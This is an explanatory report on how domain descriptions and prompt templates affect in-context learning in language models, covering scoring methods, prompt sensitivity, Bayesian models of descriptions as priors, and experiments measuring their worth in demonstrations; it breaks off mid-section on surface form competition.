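# Domain descriptions, prompt templates and prompt sensitivity in in-context learning

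## How a prompt is put together and how a prediction is read from it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from information in its prompt, the text it receives as input. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. The information may be a sentence about the task, a few solved examples, or both. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the practice widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in the TriviaQA benchmark with no solved examples in the prompt and 71.2% with them.

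A domain description is a fixed sentence, often placed at the top of a prompt, that says what kind of material follows, such as film reviews or questions on computer science. It takes little effort to write and seems likely to help. Whether it moves the model's predictions in the direction its content implies is a separate question from how far predictions move when a prompt's wording, layout or examples change but the task does not (prompt sensitivity). Evidence about prompt sensitivity is easy to mistake for evidence about the effect of the description's content.

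### Next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The program can use sampling, which picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

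Arranging text so that the answer comes next turns a task into next-token prediction. For example, if a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", a good model should assign a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" after "Charles". The model processes instructions like any other text, so they affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

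Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Prompt Report* that the word "learning" can mislead, because a prompt may only specify a task that the model already met in training. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, separate recognising a skill from acquiring a new one. The best-known account of recognition treats it as Bayesian inference about which task is at hand. Brown and colleagues meant the term "in-context learning" to be neutral between the two, but many later theoretical papers narrowed it to learning from solved examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a wide sense that covers any use of earlier context to improve later predictions. This report needs the wide sense because the narrow one would exclude a domain description with no examples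 after it.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, often with later stages that reward the answers people prefer.

The two kinds of model respond differently to the same prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, responds as if the text were a question. It names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms in office and stops.

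A domain description may work differently in base and instruction-tuned models. For a base model, a line announcing film reviews is evidence about what kind of document the prompt is. An instruction-tuned model may treat the same line as part of a request. It also receives the prompt inside a chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking and ends with one that opens the model's own turn. The template usually has room for a system message, which comes before anything the user writes. The person running the test has to choose whether to put the domain description there or in the user's message, and that choice is part of the prompt.

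### The prompt as a formula

Most experiments build their prompts by joining strings in a fixed order. In the notation of Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, slightly simplified:

$$\text{prompt}(x) = I \oplus T(x_1, y_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(x_k, y_k) \oplus Q(x)$$

The sign ⊕ means "followed by". *I* is the opening text, an instruction or a domain description. Each *T* is a demonstration, an example input with its answer in a fixed layout. *Q* is the new input *x*, the query, in the same layout but with the answer left blank. Dwivedi and Soni sort news articles into four categories. Their *I* contains a list of the categories and an instruction to give only the category name. Each *T* consists of "Article:" and the text, then "Category:" and the label on a new line. *Q* ends after "Category:".

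A prompt with no demonstrations (*k* = 0) is zero-shot, and one with a small number of them is few-shot. The prompt template is everything that stays the same from item to item, including the field names, line breaks and opening text. Schulhoff and colleagues define a template as a function with one or more slots, which becomes a prompt when the slots are filled.

The demonstrations in the formula are ordered, so the same *k* examples in a different order make a different prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists order as a component of the prompt, alongside the format and the examples themselves. The text *I* can be an instruction, which tells the model what to do with the items, or a description in the strict sense, which only tells it what they are. Real templates often combine the two. A sample prompt that Jurafsky and Martin take from the benchmark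 MMLU opens by announcing multiple choice questions about high school computer science, which gives both the form of the task and its subject. This report uses "domain description" for any fixed text that says what kind of material or task the items belong to. When a description that combines both changes a score, it takes further work to find out which part caused the change.

### One review, three prompts

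Take the review "Asleep within ten minutes." and ask whether it is positive or negative. A bare template, in a layout that *Batch Calibration* (2023) uses for sentiment, gives this:

```
Review: Asleep within ten minutes.
Sentiment:
```

Here *I* is empty and *k* is 0, so the prompt is nothing but *Q(x)*. The field name "Sentiment:" hints at the task, and its position at the end makes the answer the natural next token. But nothing says what the review is about, and that matters, because the sentence is praise for a mattress and a complaint about a thriller. Now add a domain description:

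```
The following are reviews of thrillers.

Review: Asleep within ten minutes.
Sentiment:
```

The first line is *I*. It doesn't mention sentiment, doesn't list the permitted answers and doesn't say how to choose between them. What it does supply is a reason to read the review as a complaint, so its content implies a direction: "negative" should become more probable relative to "positive". With two demonstrations the prompt becomes:

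```
The following are reviews of thrillers.

Review: The last twist floored me.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Flat characters and a limp ending.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Asleep within ten minutes.
Sentiment:
```

The two middle blocks, *T(x₁, y₁)* and *T(x₂, y₂)*, are demonstrations. They show that the answer is a single lower-case word and which two words are in use. They also reveal the domain, because they mention twists and characters, which would not apply to a mattress. The description therefore repeats some of what the demonstrations convey, whereas in the zero-shot prompt there are no demonstrations to repeat. If the description has only a small effect when demonstrations are present, that could mean that the model doesn't use descriptions or that this one had little left to add.

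### Two ways of reading an answer

The model's output after "Sentiment:" is still a list of probabilities, and somebody has to turn it into a verdict.

Label-probability scoring takes as the answer whichever listed option the model finds most probable. For the review, the evaluator looks up the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" and ignores every other token. When an option runs to several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Evaluators usually add logarithms instead:

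$$L(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with three options each, therefore divides the sum by the option's length. This can change which option is chosen. A one-token option with a log-probability of −2.0 scores higher on the sum than a three-token option with −0.9 per token (−2.0 against −2.7), but lower on the average (−2.0 against −0.9). Brown and colleagues used the per-token average on most multiple-choice tasks, but on a few they divided an option's probability by its probability after a generic cue such as "Answer:", which removes some of the advantage of common phrases. This is related to calibration, which corrects answer probabilities for preferences the model has before it is given the question.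 Lambert notes that with lettered options, one can score either the letter or the full text of the answer.

In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and the evaluator then judges the text. Commonly, a small program called a parser searches the text for one of the permitted labels and records a failure if it finds none. A strict parser may accept only the label by itself, while a lenient one also finds it inside a sentence. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a version without options, in which a second model compares the free answer with a reference answer. All these methods face what Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call the Key Problem: the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are language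 models themselves. Multiple choice is popular largely because it avoids this problem.

The choice of method depends partly on the model. Lambert reports that label-probability scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, which may not answer in a usable form, and that generation is standard after instruction tuning. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of base-model benchmarks, uses both, scoring every option's log-likelihood on multiple-choice tasks and decoding text on generative ones. Many companies that sell access to a model do not expose the probabilities, so outside evaluators have to use the generated text.

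The two methods can disagree about the same output. Suppose that after the thriller prompt a base model gives "bored" a probability of 0.35, "negative" 0.30 and "positive" 0.15, with the other 0.20 spread thinly over other tokens. (These numbers, and those below, are invented.) Label-probability scoring compares 0.30 with 0.15 and returns "negative", which is right. Greedy decoding writes "bored", the parser finds no permitted label, and the item counts as wrong, although "bored" is a sensible reading of the review.

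The disagreement can also go the other way. An instruction-tuned model might put 0.90 on "The", as the start of a full sentence, 0.03 on "positive" and 0.02 on "negative", then write that the reader found the book dull and that the sentiment is negative. A lenient parser would read this as "negative", which is correct. Label-probability scoring uses only the 5% of probability on the two labels, so it returns "positive", which is wrong. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the first token's probabilities with the text the model goes on to write.

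So a description can appear to help under one method and have no effect under the other. Suppose the opening line raises the probability of "negative" from 0.30 to 0.40, lowers "bored" from 0.35 to 0.25, and leaves "positive" unchanged. Greedy decoding now writes "negative", and the item goes from wrong to right. Label-probability scoring already got the item right, so its accuracy doesn't change. Under either method, accuracy can stay the same even when probabilities change a lot, because it changes only when the prediction does. Probabilities, where they are available, are therefore a more sensitive measure of a description's effect.

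### Steering and prompt sensitivity

Steering here means moving predictions in the direction the description's content implies, by more than irrelevant text of the same form does. Prompt sensitivity means change in a model's outputs or score between prompts that pose the same task. Replacing "Sentiment:" with "Opinion:", putting the two fields on one line, or picking two other thriller reviews as demonstrations keeps the task the same, so any change that results is prompt sensitivity. The effect of replacing "thrillers" with "mattresses" is not, because that replacement changes the right answer.

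We want a model to respond to the second kind of change and not to the first. A model that ignored the opening line would be perfectly stable when that line was reworded, but nobody could use the line to steer it.

The definition of steering includes the clause about irrelevant text because comparing the bare template with the template plus a description does not isolate the effect of the description's content. The added line also makes the prompt longer, moves the review further from the start and puts a formal English sentence where there was none. If the model is sensitive to such changes, its predictions will move whatever the line is about. Suppose that *p*, the share of "negative" in the combined probability of the two labels, is 0.67 with the bare template, 0.80 with the thriller line and 0.78 with "The following are records of rainfall." in the same position. Then adding an irrelevant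 line accounts for 11 of the 13 points gained with the thriller line, leaving 2 points attributable to the description's content.

Direction matters as well as size. A line might make "negative" more probable for every review it precedes, perhaps because the word "thrillers" keeps grim company in the training text, and on "Asleep within ten minutes." this would pass for understanding. A second review exposes it:

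| Review | Direction implied by "thrillers" | Direction implied by "mattresses" |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep within ten minutes. | negative | positive |
| Kept me awake all night. | positive | negative |

A general bias toward one label shifts both rows in the same direction, whereas a model that uses the content must shift them in opposite directions and reverse both shifts when the domain changes. Length and layout seem unlikely to produce that pattern.

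Even a carefully chosen control sentence, such as the rainfall line, has associations of its own that may push predictions up or down unpredictably. Comparing a description with only one such sentence therefore measures the quirks of that sentence as well as the effect of the description's content. Several irrelevant sentences, matched to the description in length, form and position, provide an average to compare against. They also show how much predictions vary when the added text has nothing to do with the task. A description's effect can be attributed to its content only if it is large relative to that variation.

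## A description as prior information about the task

Comparing a description with irrelevant text of the same form shows how much its content changes predictions. To judge how much the content should change them, we also need an account of how an ideal predictor would use the description, which Bayesian statistics offers. A Bayesian predictor starts with probabilities over the possible tasks (the prior), updates them using evidence (which gives the posterior), and averages its predictions over the tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

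### Inferring a hidden concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that each document a model trains on has a hidden concept, such as "encyclopedia biography", which governs which words tend to follow others. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts its highest probability on "Polish". On this account, it does so because the first two lines point to biographies, where a nationality often follows a name.

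In symbols:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The left side is the probability of an answer given the prompt. On the right, the first factor is the probability of that answer if the concept were known, and the second is the probability of the concept given everything in the prompt. The integral averages the first factor over all concepts, weighted by the second.

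With only two concepts, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. Take the review "Asleep within ten minutes." again, and suppose, with invented numbers, that it is negative with probability 0.9 if the document contains thriller reviews and 0.2 if it contains mattress reviews. If the bare template leaves the two concepts equally likely, the prediction for "negative" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If a line describing the reviews as thriller reviews raises the weight of the first concept to 0.95, the prediction rises to 0.865. The added line changes only the weights, not the model's knowledge about thrillers and mattresses.

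Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, examples push almost all the weight onto the right concept. Write θ* for the concept behind the examples and θ for a rival. After *n* examples, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)} \times \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}$$

where $r_n(\theta)$ compares how probable the prompt is under the two concepts, as an average log ratio per example. If that average settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. When each example is half as probable under the rival, ten examples cut its relative weight by a factor of 1,024.

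The proof is difficult because prompts are unusual documents. A biography rarely goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every transition between examples is improbable even under the right concept. The theorem therefore requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh the error from these transitions, which is easier when examples are long. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training text perfectly, that the text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple generators in which an unseen state produces each token), and that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

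To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept, and when the prompts came from concepts absent in training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, so prompt sensitivity was large even in this controlled setting.

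Their prompts contain examples and no descriptions, but a description can be added to the equation by replacing the last ratio, $p(\theta)/p(\theta^*)$, with the same ratio given the description. This changes the odds once, whereas each new example multiplies them again. A description should therefore matter most when there are few examples, and enough examples should outweigh any description that leaves the right concept some probability.

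### Specificity and reliability

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) builds its theory on that step. It treats a description as a prior over tasks with two properties, specificity and reliability. Specificity is how much the description narrows down the task, given that it is about the right one. An instruction to write a report in the style of an accountant leaves most of the task open, while a step-by-step workflow leaves little open. Reliability, *p*, is the probability that the description is about the right task. It can be below 1 because an instruction may be out of date or meant for a different job.

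Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of tasks when there is no description, and $Q_{\text{desc}}$ the distribution that follows from the description if it is relevant, meaning about the right task. An ideal predictor that has read the description but seen no demonstrations should then believe

$$p\,Q_{\text{desc}} + (1-p)\,Q_0$$

With probability *p* the description applies, and otherwise the prior is the same as it would be without a description. Statisticians use the same mixture in clinical trials to borrow outside data that may not apply to the new patients. A description is irrelevant here only if its content is independent of the task, so a somewhat inaccurate description of the right task counts as relevant but less specific.

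Nguyen and colleagues use linear regression because it lets them express both properties as exact numbers, which nobody can read off from an ordinary English sentence. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) used the same setting to study learning from examples alone. A task is a hidden list of *d* numbers, *w*. An input *x* is another list of *d* numbers, and the output is $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ plus random noise with variance 1. Without a description, each number in *w* varies around zero with variance $\tau_0^2$. A description supplies a list of guesses, *m*, and if it is relevant, each true number lies within about τ of its guess. Specificity is the precision $c = 1/\tau^2$, so a description with *c* = 100 locates each number to within about 0.1. In the examples below, *d* = 5 and $\tau_0^2$ = 10, so the typical distance from zero without a description is about 3.2.

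### Counting a description in demonstrations

A description and a demonstration are different things, and comparing them takes a common unit. Nguyen and colleagues adapt one from Bayesian statistics, the effective sample size (ESS). Let $R^{\text{base}}(n)$ be a predictor's expected squared error after *n* demonstrations with no description, and $R^{\text{desc}}(n)$ its error when it has the description as well. Find the number of demonstrations *n*\* at which the first error falls to the level of the second. Then

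$$\text{ESS}_n = n^* - n, \qquad \text{where } R^{\text{base}}(n^*) = R^{\text{desc}}(n)$$

If four demonstrations and a description do as well as fourteen demonstrations alone, the description is worth ten demonstrations. This definition uses only errors, so it applies to a language model as well as to an ideal predictor. But ESS compares each predictor only with itself, so a model that learns slowly from demonstrations can have a large ESS and still predict poorly.

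Consider a fully reliable description, *p* = 1, and no demonstrations. The best prediction simply uses the guesses *m*, and its error is *d*/*c*, which for *d* = 5 and *c* = 100 is 0.05. A predictor with *t* demonstrations and almost no prior knowledge has error *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1). The two are equal when

$$t = c + d + 1$$

which is 106 here. If every demonstration gave equal information about all five numbers, the description would be worth exactly *c* = 100. Random inputs don't do that. They constrain some directions less than others, and a predictor without the description needs *d* + 1 further demonstrations to make up for it.

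That extra value shrinks once the predictor with the description has demonstrations too. After 100 demonstrations, the description is worth another 103, and in the long run its value tends to *c* minus the precision of the original prior, or 99.9. The formula *c* + *d* + 1 is also a limit that applies when almost nothing is known without the description, and it is less accurate for vague descriptions. At *c* = 1, for example, it gives 7, while the true value is 5.9.

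Many descriptions cover only part of a task. If a reliable description with *c* = 100 fixes three of the five numbers and leaves the other two open, it is worth 3.2 demonstrations at first, because the two open numbers account for nearly all the error. After 100 demonstrations have narrowed those down, it is worth 44.0. A domain description seems partial in this way, since naming the subject of the reviews doesn't specify the labels or the rule for choosing between them. It could therefore have a small effect in a zero-shot prompt and a larger one once examples have settled the rest.

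### What a small chance of irrelevance costs

Suppose now that the same description, with *c* = 100, has one chance in ten of being about the wrong task. Before any demonstrations, nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. The best an ideal predictor can do is shrink the guesses towards zero by the factor *p*, using 0.9*m* in place of *m*. This falls a little short when the description is relevant and goes badly wrong when it isn't. The expected error is

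$$R^{\text{desc}}(0) = d\left[(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2 + p^2\tau^2\right]$$

With these numbers, the error is 5 × (0.19 × 10 + 0.81 × 0.01), or about 9.54, compared with 0.05 for a reliable description and 50 for no description. Almost all of the error comes from the first term, which does not contain τ, so making the description more specific does not reduce that term.

How many demonstrations would reach the same error? When little is known beforehand, *t* demonstrations (with *t* below *d*) settle *t* directions of the task and leave *d* − *t* untouched, for an error of about $(d-t)\tau_0^2$. This equals the floor $(1-p^2)\tau_0^2 d$ when

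$$t = p^2 d$$

which is 4.05 for *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 5. The exact value at $\tau_0^2$ = 10 is slightly higher, 4.7. So a one-in-ten chance of irrelevance cuts the description's initial worth from about 106 demonstrations to 4.7. Raising *c* from 1 to 100 multiplies the value of a reliable description by about eighteen, but takes the unreliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

The ceiling is *p*²*d* rather than *pd* because the predictor has no information about whether the description applies. With that information, the ceiling would be *pd*, or 4.5, which is higher by *p*(1 − *p*)*d* = 0.45. The value *p*²*d* is specific to this regression model, but a ceiling exists more generally. Under squared error in this kind of regression, whatever the shape of the two distributions, the error with the description and no demonstrations is at least 1 − *p* times the error without the description.

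The unreliable description becomes more useful as demonstrations accumulate, because they test it. If the outputs fit the guesses *m*, the probability of relevance rises and the predictor can rely on the precise guesses; otherwise it can drop them. The description's value rises slowly at first. It is worth 4.63 further demonstrations after three, 6.7 after five, 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after 100.

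| Description (*d* = 5) | Worth with no demonstrations | Worth after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, *c* = 100 | 106 | 103 |
| Reliable, *c* = 100, covers 3 of 5 numbers | 3.2 | 44.0 |
| Reliability 0.9, *c* = 100 | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Reliable but vague, *c* ≈ 0.52 | 4.7 | 0.45 |

The last two rows start with equal values and end with very different ones. In a zero-shot prompt, a precise description that may be wrong helps as much as a vague one that is certainly right, so an experimenter who tests only zero-shot prompts cannot tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues recommend accompanying an instruction that may be wrong with demonstrations that let the model check it.

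### Transformers trained on the task itself

To test whether trained networks come near the ideal predictor, the same team trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on this regression problem. A special token gave the networks the guesses *m* but not *c* or *p*, so they had to learn both from training. When descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks came close to the ideal. The largest shortfall was 14.3 demonstrations against 16.1.

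When descriptions were more or less reliable in testing than in training, the networks weighted them according to their reliability in training. Networks trained with a tenth of the descriptions irrelevant gave every description a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where all descriptions were relevant, and reached only 60% of the achievable value. Networks trained on perfectly reliable descriptions kept using the description whatever the demonstrations showed. In tests where a tenth of the descriptions were irrelevant, this meant that the description raised their average error when there were six or more demonstrations. If something similar holds for language models, the weight they give to an opening line depends partly on how often such lines were accurate in their training text.

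Huang and Ge (2025), in *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, study the same kind of problem with a different description, which gives the mean of the inputs, μ, and no information about *w*. They prove that a simplified one-layer Transformer, trained with enough examples per prompt, learns to subtract μ from the example inputs. Without this subtraction, the mean distorts the network's estimate of the relationship between inputs and outputs, and fixed weights cannot correct for a mean that changes from task to task. In their experiments, networks given the description outperformed networks without it at every depth and input layout tested.

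An ideal Bayesian predictor would gain nothing from this descriptor. It already sees the inputs, and μ is independent of *w*, so learning μ does not change the posterior over *w*. The descriptor helps the network by replacing a computation that the network does badly. A domain description such as "The following are reviews of thrillers." is also about the inputs, so if it improves accuracy, the model may have learned something about the task from it, or the description may have made the rest of the prompt easier to process.

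### Coin flips and stated biases

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained language models on predicting a coin flip, one of the simplest tasks with a known right answer. Each prompt included a sentence giving the percentage of flips that come up heads. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" with the stated percentage, averaging over 50 wordings of the prompt.

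The coin bias stated in the prompt had little effect on base models, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% regardless. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, at least within the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Actual flips in the prompt had much more effect. Three were enough to improve the predictions significantly, though even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the coin. Gupta and colleagues also switched the coin from 75% heads to 25% halfway through a run of 100 flips. The predictions followed a Bayesian update that gives older flips slightly less weight, and in some cases the fit was almost perfect. The models thus used demonstrations roughly as the theory prescribes but made little use of the description. The experiment can't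 show whether they ignored the description or treated it as unreliable, because either would keep their predictions close to their own prior before any flips. The models are also all small by current standards and date from 2024 or earlier.

### Weighing a description against data

Nguyen and colleagues gave newer models a task that separates the two properties. The demonstrations are a few numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 60, and the model has to predict the next one. A one-sentence description states that the mean of that distribution itself came from a normal distribution with, for example, mean 510 and standard deviation 30. The specificity *c* is now the ratio of the two variances, 60²/30² = 4, so the description specifies the mean as precisely as four demonstrations would.

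For *n* numbers with average $\bar{y}$, an ideal predictor that trusts the description answers

$$\frac{c\,m + n\,\bar{y}}{c + n}$$

Suppose *m* = 510 and two demonstrations average 450. If the sentence gives a standard deviation of 60, then *c* = 1 and the answer is (510 + 900)/3 = 470. With a standard deviation of 30, *c* = 4 and the answer is (2,040 + 900)/6 = 490. With 10, *c* = 36 and the answer is (18,360 + 900)/38, or about 507. The three prompts have the same data and the same guess, but reducing the stated standard deviation moves the right answer from near the data to near the guess.

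The team ran six models on the same 200 tasks. Five ran both with and without reasoning (intermediate working before the final answer), and the sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, ran only with reasoning. The table gives each model's ESS for the most specific description, *c* = 36, as the median over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. The last column is for a control described below.

| Predictor | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning, precision misstated as *c* = 4 |
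|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | over 60 (34) | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | over 60 (24) | 8.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 28 | 8.5 |

Without reasoning, every model gained less than a third of the description's value. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6, Gemma and Qwen predicted almost exactly as the ideal predictor does, with typical errors within 0.3 of its 9.4. The two entries over 60 are artefacts of the measurement method, because Qwen and gpt-oss stop improving at about 32 listed numbers, and no number of demonstrations up to 64 makes them as accurate as the description does. The figures in brackets use the ideal predictor's learning curve instead. gpt-oss does fall short of the ideal predictor, because it makes arithmetic errors in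 about 2% of its answers, such as swapping the two precisions.

A model might score well here just by relying on every description, because a more specific description also comes with a more accurate guess. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate guesses from the *c* = 36 prompts but stated a standard deviation of 30, which corresponds to *c* = 4. An ideal predictor that uses the stated value should rely on the guess less, and its ESS should fall from 34.6 to 13.7. With reasoning, the ESS of GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma fell to between 11 and 14. Without reasoning, the ESS of Qwen and gpt-oss fell by a quarter or less, compared with three fifths for the ideal predictor. The control is unusually clean evidence of steering because only the stated number differs between the two versions of the prompt.

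Without reasoning, the newer models show the same pattern as in the coin-flip study, with data outweighing the description. Computing a precision-weighted average takes several steps, and a model that must answer immediately may get the arithmetic wrong even if it has processed the description. Without reasoning, 77% of Opus 4.6's replies matched none of the simple rules that the team tried, such as repeating the guess, averaging the data, or counting the description as one more number.

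### When the prompt admits that the description may be wrong

The experimenters also tested three of the models, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 5.5, with descriptions whose reliability was stated in the prompt. Each description was given a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. The experimenters ran each task once with a relevant description and once with an irrelevant one, then weighted the errors 90 to 10 to match the stated reliability.

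The warning lowers the ideal ESS from 34.6 to 5.0. Nearly all of the remaining value comes from noticing when the listed numbers and the description disagree, since a predictor that always keeps the probability of relevance at 0.9 has an ESS of only 0.3. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8, Opus 4.6 reached 5.0 and Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 reached about 1.

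These figures depend on what the prompt says will hold if the description is wrong. In a second design, the prompt said only that the mean would then be "unknown", and most of the models stopped updating. At a stated reliability of 50%, 89% of GPT-6 Sol's replies, 80% of Opus 4.6's and 100% of Gemma's were within 2 of the answer that keeps the weights fixed at one half regardless of the data. When the prompt specified the alternative, 90% of GPT-6 Sol's replies and 98% of Opus 4.6's agreed with the full Bayesian answer. The shorter warning does not determine a unique right answer, though, because the strength of the evidence against a description depends on what else might be true. Still, ordinary instructions almost never specify the alternatives.

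### From stated numbers to ordinary sentences

The agreement with the theory also weakens when the wording becomes informal. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the sentence about a normal distribution with "Its mean is about *m*, give or take τ" in prompts to Haiku 5.5. Even among the replies that contained reasoning, 71% repeated *m*. With a vague description and four demonstrations, the right weight on the description is 0.20, and Haiku's was 0.72. With one demonstration, where the right weight is 0.50, Gemma 4 12B without reasoning gave the description a weight of 0.34 under the formal wording and 1.00 under the informal one. "Give or take" does not define a distribution, so part of the change may be a reasonable response to a looser statement, but the wording changed the description's influence considerably even though its two numbers stayed the same.

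In one experiment with descriptions in words, the model had to sort messages into two folders by a hidden rule. There were 60 equally likely rules, each combining two properties of a message. A specific note narrowed these to 2, and a broad note to 20. When the prompt already had two sorted messages as demonstrations, adding the specific note helped Haiku 5.5 as much as 9.9 more demonstrations would have, and GPT-6 Sol as much as 9.5, both with reasoning. The ideal was 11.4.

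The broad note was true and named one of the two properties that the rule uses, but it was worth nothing to an ideal predictor before any demonstrations. It left 20 of the 60 rules possible, and for any message a quarter of those 20 choose the first folder, the same proportion as among all 60, so the prediction does not change. After two sorted messages, the note was worth 1.4. A true description can therefore leave every zero-shot prediction unchanged even when the predictor fully understands it, so an experiment that finds no shift does not show that the model ignored the text.

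Researchers disagree about how far the Bayesian reading extends beyond such constructed tasks. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained sequence models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled settings, but points out that the theorem of Xie and colleagues does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. Close agreement with Bayesian predictions also does not show that training itself is a form of Bayesian updating. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that in-context learning in language models can violate the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian predictor's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the predictions behave in a Bayesian way, and make no claim about the model's internal workings. That weaker claim is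 enough to justify using the ideal predictor as a standard of comparison, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

The Gaussian setting simplifies what a description can be. A description there points to a single best guess, whereas "film reviews" covers many possible tasks. It is also either about the right task or entirely irrelevant, but a real description can be right about the subject and wrong about the labels. Real instructions seldom state their reliability and hardly ever their precision, so the model has to infer both from the wording and its training. We can't specify *c* or *p* for the line "The following are reviews of thrillers.", so we can't calculate how far an ideal predictor would move. An experimenter can still measure how far the answer probabilities move and in which direction.

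## How a fixed domain string changes answer probabilities

Even a short fixed string makes some answers more probable than others when the prompt contains no question. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 only the closing words of a prompt, such as "because" or "the answer is:", and picked whichever option the model rated most probable next. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the largest GPT-3 model was right 10.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the options that sound most natural after "the answer is:" are usually wrong. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the string "answer:" leads each model to give the same answer to every question, but that answer differs between models. Two sizes of GPT-3 scored 62.2% and two scored 37.8%, which are the shares of the two answers in the data.

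Plain label-probability scoring mixes this preference with the evidence from the question. To measure how much a question or a description changes an answer's probability, we need to know the probability without it.

### Competition between wordings

One question in the CommonsenseQA benchmark asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. Because probabilities sum to one, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher even though most of the probability is on the right idea. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one wording of an idea.

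Answers with trivially different wordings can have very different probabilities. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In natural logarithms, that makes the second about 55 times less probable, though it explains the closing just as well. Both were less probable than "it was crowded", which is a poorer explanation in more ordinary words.

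### Dividing by the probability after the domain string

The remedy starts from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable an answer *y* becomes once the model has the question *x*:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. Since $P(x)$ is the same for every option, ranking options by this quantity is the same as ranking them by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. Every option is then scored by the probability of the same string, so the number of other wordings an answer has no longer matters.

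In practice $P(y)$ is hard to estimate. Models train on documents and not on loose phrases, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of an answer with nothing before it varied wildly. They therefore condition on the domain:

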